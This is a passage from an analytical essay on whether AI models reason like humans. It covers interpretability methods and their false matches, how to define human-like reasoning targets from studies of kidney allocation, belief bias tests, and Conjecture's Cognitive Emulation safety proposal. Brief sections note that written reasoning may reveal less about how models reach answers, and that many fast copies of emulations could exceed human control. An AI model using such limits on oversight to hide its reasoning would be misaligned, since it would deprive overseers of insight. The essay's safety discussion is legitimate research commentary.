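Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm notes whether the giver was the first or second person named, then answers with the other one. When the map was a neural network, the score reached 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

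They also followed one model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is reasonable if networks store information linearly, which many researchers assume. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stated that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, though small networks trained on artificial tasks have done so. If a model uses a non-linear form, a researcher who allows only linear maps may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the intermediate result.

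Another proposal is to report how complex a map has to be to reach a given score, but there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy. A map should also work on new kinds of input. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, the scores were low. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control, because a high score there can't come from anything the network has learned.

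Even a linear map can produce a false match. Imagine a network that adds two-digit numbers without carrying. One of its units, c, is 1 when the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, but nothing in the network uses c. Another unit, t, holds the tens digit of the answer, and the network reads the answer from it. For 27 + 64 = 91, c is 1 and t is 9.

A linear map can describe the same two units with the quantities c and t − c, which are 1 and 8. The researcher swaps in c = 0 from 18 + 11 and keeps t − c at 8. Mapping these values back gives t = 8, so the network answers 81, as if it had failed to carry the one. This would work for every pair of sums, although the network never carries. The map made t change whenever the researcher changed c, but the network has no such connection between them.

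*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls a false match like this a parasite feature and reports one in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but earlier benchmark tests that used rotations had found no carrying step in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activity and then applies a further linear transformation to two of its dimensions. With this map, swaps changed the tens digit much as the schoolbook method predicts.

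When the researchers removed those two dimensions from the model's activity, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The small drop doesn't prove that the model never used those dimensions, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the same kind of map could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of carrying would do.

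This matters for comparisons with people because carrying is a human procedure that a researcher would look for. A researcher who relied only on the swap score would have reported that Llama adds the way children learn to at school. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also show a sounder match, in a model that makes its verbs agree with their subjects. The direction in the model's activity that separated singular from plural subjects largely coincided with the one that changed the verb. For carrying, the corresponding directions were at right angles.

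### How much of a model researchers can explain

To test whether a model uses a human procedure, researchers need to identify only the few intermediate results that the procedure involves, not explain the whole model. Often they can't do even that. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are therefore a biased sample, and behaviour that looks orderly and human-like may be easier to trace than the rest.

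Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team now favours research likely to help safety work within about 18 months.

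One of Lindsey's reasons also applies to comparing models with people. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, written reasoning will reveal less about how models reach their answers, so researchers will depend more on internal tests.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that earlier evidence of neurons mixing unrelated concepts was misread. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could often swap neurons directly, without training a map that might add a step the network doesn't have. But in the small networks that Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied, swapping neurons directly generally gave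 the lowest scores. Even a neuron with a clear meaning may not hold the intermediate result that a theory of human reasoning requires.

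## Defining human-like reasoning as a target

Every method so far compares a model with some account of how people reason. A developer who wants a model to reason like a person has to choose that account first, and reasonable choices can conflict. Two doctors may follow different rules, and a doctor's decisions may not match their own principles.

### Which level to match

A model could resemble a doctor choosing a transplant recipient in its neural activity, its algorithm, the factors it weighs or the values it applies. Similarity at one level doesn't guarantee similarity at another. For example, two doctors may both want to save as many years of life as possible, but one may look at predicted life-years and the other at age.

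Requiring a model to match human neural activity is too strict a test of human-like reasoning. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that if the definition of an ability includes its physical implementation, a silicon computer can never have that ability, whatever experiments find. Requiring only that a model share human values is too loose, because two people who both want to be fair may disagree about whether waiting time should count.

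Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest aiming in between, at the factors people consciously weigh in a particular kind of decision. They cite research in which clinicians wanted an AI to weigh the factors they would normally consider. The right level of detail may also depend on the job. A radiologist may care most about details of a scan, while an internal medicine specialist may care more about test results and the patient's circumstances.

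The factors people consciously weigh may not drive their choices, as the stocking experiment suggests. A doctor might claim to weigh life-years and waiting time, but also tend to pick whichever patient comes first on the form. A model that weighed only life-years and waiting time would match the doctor's account but leave out the effect of the patients' order on the doctor's choices.

Keswani and colleagues accept that self-reports can be wrong and suggest checking them against other measurements. A researcher could record which hidden facts the doctor asks to see first, or change a factor the doctor called important and see whether the choice changes. Such checks can reveal when the doctor names a factor but doesn't use it, though they are less likely to reveal an influence nobody thought to test, such as the order of the patients on the form.

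Factors are probably still the best level to aim at, because a researcher can hide or change a factor for both a person and a model. But the target also has to include how the person combines the factors, since rules A and B from the transplant case combine the same two differently.

### Which person to match

Experts and lay people can disagree about how a decision should be made. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. It also cites a study in which kidney specialists prioritised patients' health and preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers.

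Individuals within one of these groups also differ. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 lay people in the US, who imagined they were on a hospital committee and chose between pairs of kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or otherwise didn't weigh a factor in proportion to its size. One participant saw dependents "as more binary", because losing a parent is terrible whether a patient has one child or two. Another looked at life-years first and considered dependents only if the life-years were close, which is rule B with a different second factor. A third counted the points in each patient's favour.

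On one difficult pair, 12 participants chose one patient and eight chose the other. Two participants each decided by a single factor but chose different patients, because one used life-years and the other used waiting time.

Many models of moral choice are linear. Like rule A, they give each patient a weighted sum of the factors, so every extra dependent adds the same number of points. Such a model can't express the binary view of dependents. Suppose a participant makes these two choices:

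- A patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would gain five more years.
- A patient with one dependent over a patient with two who would gain one year less.

If each dependent is worth *d* points and each year of life *y* points, the first choice requires *d* > 5*y* and the second requires *y* > *d*. Together they require *y* > 5*y*, which is impossible unless extra years of life count against a patient.

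A linear model can nonetheless predict most of a person's choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted models separately to the kidney decisions of each of 55 people across two studies. Their method learns how many points each value of a factor is worth, allowing sudden jumps between values, then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies, but a standard linear model predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other.

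The two-stage model can show the thresholds. For one participant, it showed that a first dependent counted for much more than a second, and that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The linear model showed neither pattern, although its accuracy was almost as high, at 76% against 78%.

Nobody knows for certain whether this participant used those thresholds, so Cousins and colleagues also tested the method on simulated people with known rules. One simulated person gave one point each for having any dependents, waiting more than six years and having the larger gain in life-years, with some random noise. The method recovered both thresholds.

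However, the two-stage model can't express rule B, because rule B can produce circular preferences. The model can't produce these, since it gives each patient a score that doesn't depend on the other patient. Suppose three patients have life-years and waiting times of (10, 1), (8, 2) and (6, 3). Rule B prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because the gains differ by only 2 and the longer wait decides. But it prefers the first to the third, because those gains differ by 4. Seven of the 20 people interviewed disregarded small differences in a similar way, so even a method designed to capture human thresholds would miss a common kind of threshold.

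### Why an average may describe nobody

Combining people's choices can produce a rule that none of them follows. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are choosing between two patients, and Ana considers only life-years, Ben only waiting time and Cleo only dependents. If there are no ties, the majority always picks the patient who is ahead on at least two of the three factors.

A model that counts the factors in each patient's favour would therefore match the majority on every pair, although Ana, Ben and Cleo don't count. If each factor is equally likely to favour either patient, independently of the others, the model would match each person on only 75% of pairs. Counting might be a reasonable compromise for a hospital's policy, but it wouldn't describe how these three people reason. It would be easy to assume that they count, because some people do decide that way.

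It is usually best to model one person at a time, or a group of people who demonstrably use the same strategy. This takes more data from each person, and even one person's views can change. Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their opinions as they talked. One said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Researchers therefore have to specify whether the target is the person's first reaction or their view after reflection.

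### Actual or endorsed reasoning

In *Position*, Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who claims to value educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour degrees from elite universities. Suppose the manager chooses between two otherwise equal applicants 40 times and picks the one with the elite degree 32 times. A developer building a model to screen applicants for this manager could do any of the following:

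- **Copy the behaviour.** The model would favour elite degrees about 80% of the time. This is the usual approach in machine learning, but it would reproduce a preference that the manager may not know about and might reject.
- **Copy the stated principle.** The model would act on what the manager believes in, but "educational diversity" is too vague to apply directly. It could mean ignoring the university's name, or hiring from universities that the team lacks.
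- **Ask the manager to resolve the conflict.** The developer could show the manager the 32 choices, ask what explains them, and ask whether to change the model or the decisions.

Keswani and colleagues suggest the last option, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on how to do it well. Asking also has risks. In the choice-blindness experiment, people defended choices they hadn't made, so the manager might invent a respectable reason for preferring elite degrees. The question may also change the manager's mind, as happened to some participants in the interviews about kidneys.

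Whether that change is a problem depends on what the model is for. If it will screen applicants on the manager's behalf, it should probably follow the view the manager holds after seeing the evidence. A psychologist who wants to explain how the manager has been hiring needs a model that reproduces the original behaviour, including the part the manager now rejects.

The other options also need information that people may not have. Most people in the kidney interviews thought that weighting factors described their own approach well, but they could rank the factors only roughly, not give precise weights. Some also confused how they decided with the policy they would recommend. A developer who builds a model from such statements has to fill in the missing weights, and the most obvious source is the person's past choices.

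### Whether to include human biases

Belief bias makes it harder to avoid choosing between logical correctness and human likeness as the target. People are swayed by whether an argument's conclusion is believable, so a model that judges arguments purely by logic is less human-like than one that shares this bias.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 language models on 160 syllogisms. It measured how much more accurate each model was when logic and believability pointed to the same answer than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but the most accurate models had almost none. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was right 99.2% of the time when the two agreed and 98.4% when they conflicted.

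The largest gap, 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, is poor evidence of belief bias. Three-quarters of the syllogisms were nonsense versions, with conclusions such as "some zimons are not glorps", or had conclusions that the test otherwise counted as unbelievable. The published totals imply this split:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

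A model that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 syllogisms (78%) where logic and believability agree, but on only 20 of the 78 (26%) where they conflict. It would show a 52-point gap even though believability had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so its gap may come mostly from a tendency to reject arguments. Such a tendency can't explain the near-perfect scores of the best models.

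No people took this test, but the best of these models seem less human-like on syllogisms because they are better at logic. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. It warns that this may not reflect better reasoning, since models can succeed on well-known problems by matching familiar word patterns.

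People and models still share some inconsistencies on less standard problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open models on everyday reasoning and found that changing only the context or framing of a question affected both similarly. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a larger share of more capable models' errors were ones predicted by a theory of human reasoning. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more of these errors. If a model's total errors fall from 100 to 10 and its human-like errors fall from 20 to 5, the human-like share rises from 20% to 50%.

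Developers often treat belief bias as a fault to remove. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists attempts to reduce it through prompting, further training and changes to a model's internal activity. Its own system translates each syllogism into formal logic and uses a theorem prover to check whether it is valid. This approach makes sense for checking arguments, but it would not help predict which ones will persuade a jury.

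Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* that it might be unfair to criticise models for this bias, because human reasoning also includes drawing tentative conclusions from limited information. In ordinary life, a false conclusion is a good reason to doubt the premises. Someone who rejects the earlier penguin argument may have noticed that not all birds can fly, which is usually more useful than noticing that the argument is valid.

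A model meant to predict or explain people should include their biases, but one meant to act for somebody should include only the reasoning habits that person would endorse. These may include some that look like errors on a logic test.

### How close is close enough

A model can share a human bias but show it more strongly than people do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models shared people's bias in judging someone else's reasoning, but condemned that person more harshly than people did. The order of the questions also changed the models' probability estimates but not people's. Whether these models count as human-like depends on how much difference the target allows.

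Military medics seem to accept some differences more readily than others in a colleague who decides which casualties to treat first. In a 2025 study by Borders and colleagues, which Keswani and colleagues describe, medics were willing to delegate these decisions to a colleague who would take more or less personal risk than they would, as long as the difference stayed within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who prioritised patients from the colleague's own group.

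Keswani and colleagues conclude that a target may need both tolerable variation and strict limits. An average similarity score can't represent both. Suppose a medic compares two AI systems with their own reasoning on five factors, where 1 is a perfect match. One system scores 0.8 on every factor. The other favours its own side, so it scores 0.5 on group membership, but it scores 1 on the other four factors and averages 0.9. This medic would reject the second system despite its higher average. A better score would check the strict limits first and average only the factors on which some variation is acceptable.

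The medics in that study were judging colleagues, and they might be more or less tolerant of a machine. Some related evidence about machines comes from a US defence research programme on AI for battlefield triage. McVay, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that a match on several attributes predicted whether people would delegate to such a system. However, willingness to delegate shows which differences people will accept and does not measure how similar the two procedures are.

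The noise ceiling also limits how strict the target can be. If a doctor repeats only 85% of their answers when asked again, the doctor would fail a rule that requires 95% agreement with the original answers.

### Competence and performance

A model may also fail to match a person because they are tested differently. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines have neglected this distinction.

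Firestone's examples come from research on infants and animals. Infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees really do differ from people in their capacity for language.

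Firestone recommends similar adjustments for machines:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a network classifies it as a dog. When one team made the alteration work on networks that saw through a simulated human retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, if they saw it only briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks classify meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kind of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
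- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but fail abruptly if the patch gets any smaller. Networks seemed to lack this sudden drop until researchers used patches chosen for networks instead of for people.

Without such adjustments, a similarity score can be absurdly low. Firestone notes that a small child would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, despite having a human brain.

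Language models have had the same problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign the highest probability to the right completion.

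This reasoning could excuse any failure, since a defender can always blame some unknown obstacle. The claim is credible only if someone identifies the obstacle and shows that removing it makes the failure go away. That happened with the nested clauses, but in Nim's case the failure remained.

Researchers can also score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes this error, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar, where a critic might expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips. Researchers can correct for this by testing people on the same items under the same conditions and counting their mistakes too.

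The distinction also means a developer has to choose between human competence and human performance as the target. Linguists traditionally treat limited memory as a constraint on performance, so Centaur's ability to repeat 256 digits counts against it only if the target is performance. But memory limits may be part of why people ignore small differences and use thresholds. A model without those limits may gain little from using rule B, so a target that leaves out the limits may also leave out the strategy.

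### Whether people have to be the standard

A fair test may show that a model solves a problem as well as people do, but by a different method. Millière and Rathkopf, like Block, reject the conclusion that the model's ability therefore isn't genuine. They call this conclusion mechanistic chauvinism. In their view, a model can really add if it has a general method of addition, even one that people don't use, because that method works on new sums, unlike a memorised table.

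This argument concerns whether the model is competent, not whether it is cognitively aligned with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, so it may be good at addition without adding the way a particular person does. It is chauvinism to say that Haiku can't add because its method differs from that person's, but not to say that the methods differ.

Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thinking may be the only suitable standard, because people are the only undisputed example of a system that thinks using language, and language models learn from what people write. A critic could add that without this standard, any process that produces good answers could count as reasoning.

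They reply that researchers should start with human abilities as a template for what to look for, but shouldn't require every human feature. As researchers learn how models work, they can revise their idea of the ability itself. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), takes a similar approach. She regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and proposes studying it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals.

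The reply is only partly convincing. If researchers can keep revising what counts as reasoning, they need a criterion that stops them from stretching the word to fit whatever models do. Millière and Rathkopf require the method to be general and flexible. That rules out a table of memorised sums, but if the only evidence of generality is correct answers to new problems, "reasoning" means little more than success on new problems.

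For some tasks, researchers can test a model's reasoning against the rules of the task itself. Logic determines which steps of a proof follow from earlier ones, for example, so a researcher can check a model's steps without knowing how a person would have proved the same thing. The researcher still has to establish that the model used the steps it wrote.

No such rule determines whether five more years of life should outweigh six years of waiting. The only available test of a model's reasoning for such a decision is whether people would accept it, so the developer still has to decide which people's judgment to use, and whether to go by what those people do or what they endorse.

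## Whether human-like reasoning is worth having

Advocates of human-like reasoning in AI models claim that people could better predict the mistakes of a model that reasons as they do, and would have better grounds to trust it. They also claim that such a model would act for reasons people accept and handle unfamiliar cases better.

### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the US, then excluded eight who had been unusually fast or slow. Participants read about three kinds of AI:

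- **Process-hidden AI** can't give an accurate account of how it reached its output.
- **Machine-reasoning AI** gives an accurate account, but its reasoning can feel foreign and differs greatly from the participant's own.
- **Human-reasoning AI** gives an accurate account, and its design mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

The researchers told participants to assume that all three AIs were equally accurate. Of the participants, 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI, though this is a weak test because any situation counted. Participants then chose an AI for each of 16 uses. A statistically significant majority picked the human-reasoning AI for five of them, including moral advice, bail decisions and choosing military targets. Participants tended to prefer the machine-reasoning AI for fixing software and flagging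 card fraud, and the process-hidden AI for predicting the weather.

The descriptions probably influenced these answers. "Thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments, while "foreign" isn't, so some participants may have been choosing good reasoning over strange reasoning. A thoughtful, informed person might also reason quite differently from the participant.

Other questions did ask about the participant's own reasoning. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. Participants also rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, effectively on a scale from 0 to 5. Ratings for similarity to their own decisions were 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high, the smallest increase among the five qualities. The increase was 0.65 for accuracy and 0.76 for correcting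 the participant's own biases.

Asking people to choose between equally accurate systems shows which kind of reasoning they prefer, but not how much accuracy they would give up to get it. Systems with the same average accuracy can also make different mistakes. Two systems might each be right about 90 patients in 100, but one might make scattered mistakes while the other is wrong about every patient with a particular rare disease.

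The assumption of equal accuracy also removes one of the best reasons to care about a model's procedure. The skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink could match a sounder network on one hospital's pictures and do much worse at a hospital that uses ink differently. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether two systems will be equally accurate somewhere new.

### Trust and foreseeable mistakes

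The survey measured what people would like to rely on, not what they should rely on. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which dermatologists trusted a melanoma-detecting AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. A dermatologist who wrongly believes that some feature is harmless could therefore trust a model more because it makes the same mistake. To establish that this added trust is well founded, researchers would have to show that people rely on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

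People can plausibly predict a model that reasons as they do. A doctor who follows rule B from the transplant case can work out what a model that also follows it will choose. But where rule B gives a bad answer, the doctor can predict the answer without recognizing it as a mistake, because it will look right to the doctor too. Shared reasoning is most helpful for foreseeing faults that people already know they have, such as belief bias.

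There is little direct evidence on whether human-like reasoning is worth having. Keswani and colleagues say that nobody had directly tested whether it makes an AI's explanations easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that how easily people could interpret a model was unrelated to its performance. Ease of interpretation was strongly correlated with how well the model matched people's broad judgements of similarity, but six models is a very small sample.

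Training models to match human similarity judgements may make it easier for users to guess when a model is unsure. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models' uncertainty about broad comparisons with how long people took over them. Before this training, the two were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. Afterwards, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. The experiment did not test whether users could guess more easily.

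### Acting for acceptable reasons

People's preferences are better evidence about whether a delegate's reasons are acceptable, because a good delegate acts on reasons that the person it represents can accept. Suppose a hospital wants to favour patients who have waited longest and ignore age. If older patients have usually waited longer, a model that favours older patients will mostly give the answers the hospital wants. It will fail when a young patient has waited for years, and many people would object to it even before it failed.

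Keswani and colleagues cite research in which people forgave an AI's errors more readily if they believed it followed ethically sound principles. However, that belief may be wrong. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that many current methods can't verify which reasons a model used, so a developer can't deliver this benefit just by making a model's explanations sound human.

### Coping with unfamiliar cases

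*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides evidence that human-like representations help models learn. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 human similarity judgements. They predicted that models with either high or low alignment with humans would learn better from a few examples than models with moderate alignment.

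Their argument imagines a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat or a car?" The student disagrees with the teacher about similarity on a share e of such questions. Each answer then carries this much information, in bits:

information = 1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

Each answer provides 0.53 bits of information if e is 0.1, and none if e is 0.5. If e is 0.9, each answer provides 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most of the answers are reversed can flip them.

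The results had the predicted U shape. The table shows the average accuracy for each of three groups, ranked by one of the study's three measures of alignment: the five most aligned models, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned.

| Test pictures | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
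| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

This doesn't confirm the explanation, because the middle group consisted of models with average alignment, not models that disagreed with people half the time. One model family, BEiT, combined very low alignment with good learning from few examples, so the low end of the U may depend heavily on that one design. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits.

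Later results are mixed. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 models on pictures that an attacker had subtly altered. Average similarity to the brain explained at most 13% of the variation in the models' resistance, and average similarity to human behaviour at most 7%. Tests of whether a model relies on shape or texture predicted resistance much better. Robust models aren't reliably human-like either, since those that Reznik and colleagues tested didn't share people's category boundaries.

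*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that generalise better also match activity in the human visual cortex better. This is hard to reconcile with other studies in which alignment fell among the most accurate classifiers, though the studies used different measures.

Muttenthaler and colleagues have the best evidence, because they changed the alignment of existing models instead of comparing models that differed in many ways. The change helped models learn from single examples, and it consistently improved accuracy when the test pictures showed different subtypes of a category from the training pictures. So human-like representations probably help models recognise objects.

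People are good at recognising objects, though, and the benefit may not extend to tasks they find hard. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding and drug design as areas where it may be better for a model to match the laws of the physical system than to match people. Similarity judgements also do not show whether a model would benefit from reasoning in the same steps as people.

### Cognitive emulation

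*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed human-like reasoning as a safety strategy. The AI systems would copy the logic of human thought, though not the neurons, so that they would, for example, play chess well for the same reasons that people do. Developers would build them from parts they understood and keep track of any parts they didn't, which Conjecture called "Magic". This was meant to let developers keep the systems' abilities within the human range, which existing laws and institutions assume. As a test, replacing the people in any safety scheme with emulations should not drastically change how the scheme works.

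Conjecture argued that we know from long experience when human thinking works tolerably well, though it didn't claim that people are inherently safe. It thought developers could use powerful systems with human-like limits to work on the harder problem of making superhuman AI safe.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Cognitive Emulation*. Some wanted a concrete research plan, which Conjecture had withheld because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Others thought it was too late for a new approach to catch up, or that people are also hard to interpret and control. One reader replied that developers could inspect an emulation's connections, edit them and rerun it through thousands of tests, which they can't do with a person.

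That reply is reasonable, and the proposal itself relied on understandable parts to make the system safe and on human likeness mainly to limit what it could do. Another reader's objection is harder to answer. Emulations might run very fast and in many copies, so a group of them could far exceed human abilities even if each one reasoned like a person. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* also raised the worry that other developers would copy the design without its safety properties, and asked whether the project was a safer kind of AI or "just another horse entering the race".

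Conjecture later gave the idea a more practical form. Its undated page *Cognitive Emulation* describes automating real workflows with systems whose components use language models sparingly. Longterm Wiki lists a December 2024 roadmap for what Conjecture by then called "Cognitive Software". According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy founded Conjecture, led it until 2026, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligent AI. It is unclear whether Conjecture ever built a system that would pass its replacement test.

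### Whether it costs accuracy

The usual worry about human-like reasoning is that it would hold a model back. Conjecture accepted that its approach would be slower. It compared the chess programs Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and became much stronger.

Keswani and colleagues reply that a model that reasons like a person need not, in principle, be less accurate. That is true, but requiring human-like reasoning can't raise the best possible accuracy, because an unrestricted model could also reason like a person if that worked best. The requirement can still help in practice, since a model that starts with a suitable way of reasoning may need less data.

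In a study by Cousins and colleagues, a two-stage model of kidney decisions was about as accurate as a standard one. Accuracy there meant predicting a person's own choices, so copying that person's reasoning should help. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy means matching the biopsy result, and copying a doctor's reasoning might also copy the doctor's mistakes.

Keswani and colleagues want to avoid copying such faults by having AI reason as people would if they were calm and had enough time. This would remove mistakes caused by haste, but some faults persist however long people think. Developers could correct those too, as many survey participants wanted, but the model would then reason less like its users, and somebody would have to decide which habits count as faults.

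### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A model that reasons differently from people may also have something to teach them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have:

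1. They chose positions in which AlphaZero preferred one sequence of moves to others it had considered.
2. They searched for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger along the preferred sequence than along the others. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
3. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the network to play better. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
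4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
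| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a wasted move, but the pawn's advance weakened the black king. White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

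Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a grandmaster who apparently didn't learn a concept about gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle, thinking the opponent could hold on to the extra material.

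The study had no untaught group for comparison, so the players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier or because they had learned to expect strange moves. The gain is also less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight gains, three ties and two losses, whole-number changes that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain could still be statistically significant, with a p value of about 0.02 at best.

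Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters, so most of what AlphaZero uses may be much harder to teach. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that reasoning unfamiliar to grandmasters can be valuable and that they can learn some of it.

### Mistakes that don't overlap

Different reasoning can also help a person and a model catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they never disagree, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal any of them. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32 cases and are both wrong on four. Somebody who could settle every disagreement correctly would reduce the mistakes from 20 to four.

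The gain depends on how well the person settles the disagreements. If the person picks the right answer in only half of those 32 cases, the pair makes 16 + 4 = 20 mistakes, no fewer than the person alone. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a model that complements people improved the team's performance, but they also cite a 2024 review with evidence to the contrary.

Developers face a tradeoff because a model that reasons like its user may be easier to argue with but is likely to share more of the user's mistakes. One compromise is a model that reasons differently but explains its reasoning in terms the user can check. Survey participants ranked a model of this kind, with reasoning they could also modify, third for kidney allocation and self-driving cars, behind two models that used human reasoning.

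### Results that people can check

For some tasks, it doesn't matter how a model found its answer. If it reports that 3,599 is 59 × 61, anyone can check this by multiplying. In mathematics, proof-checking software tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof that passes is valid even if a model found it by a search nobody could follow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

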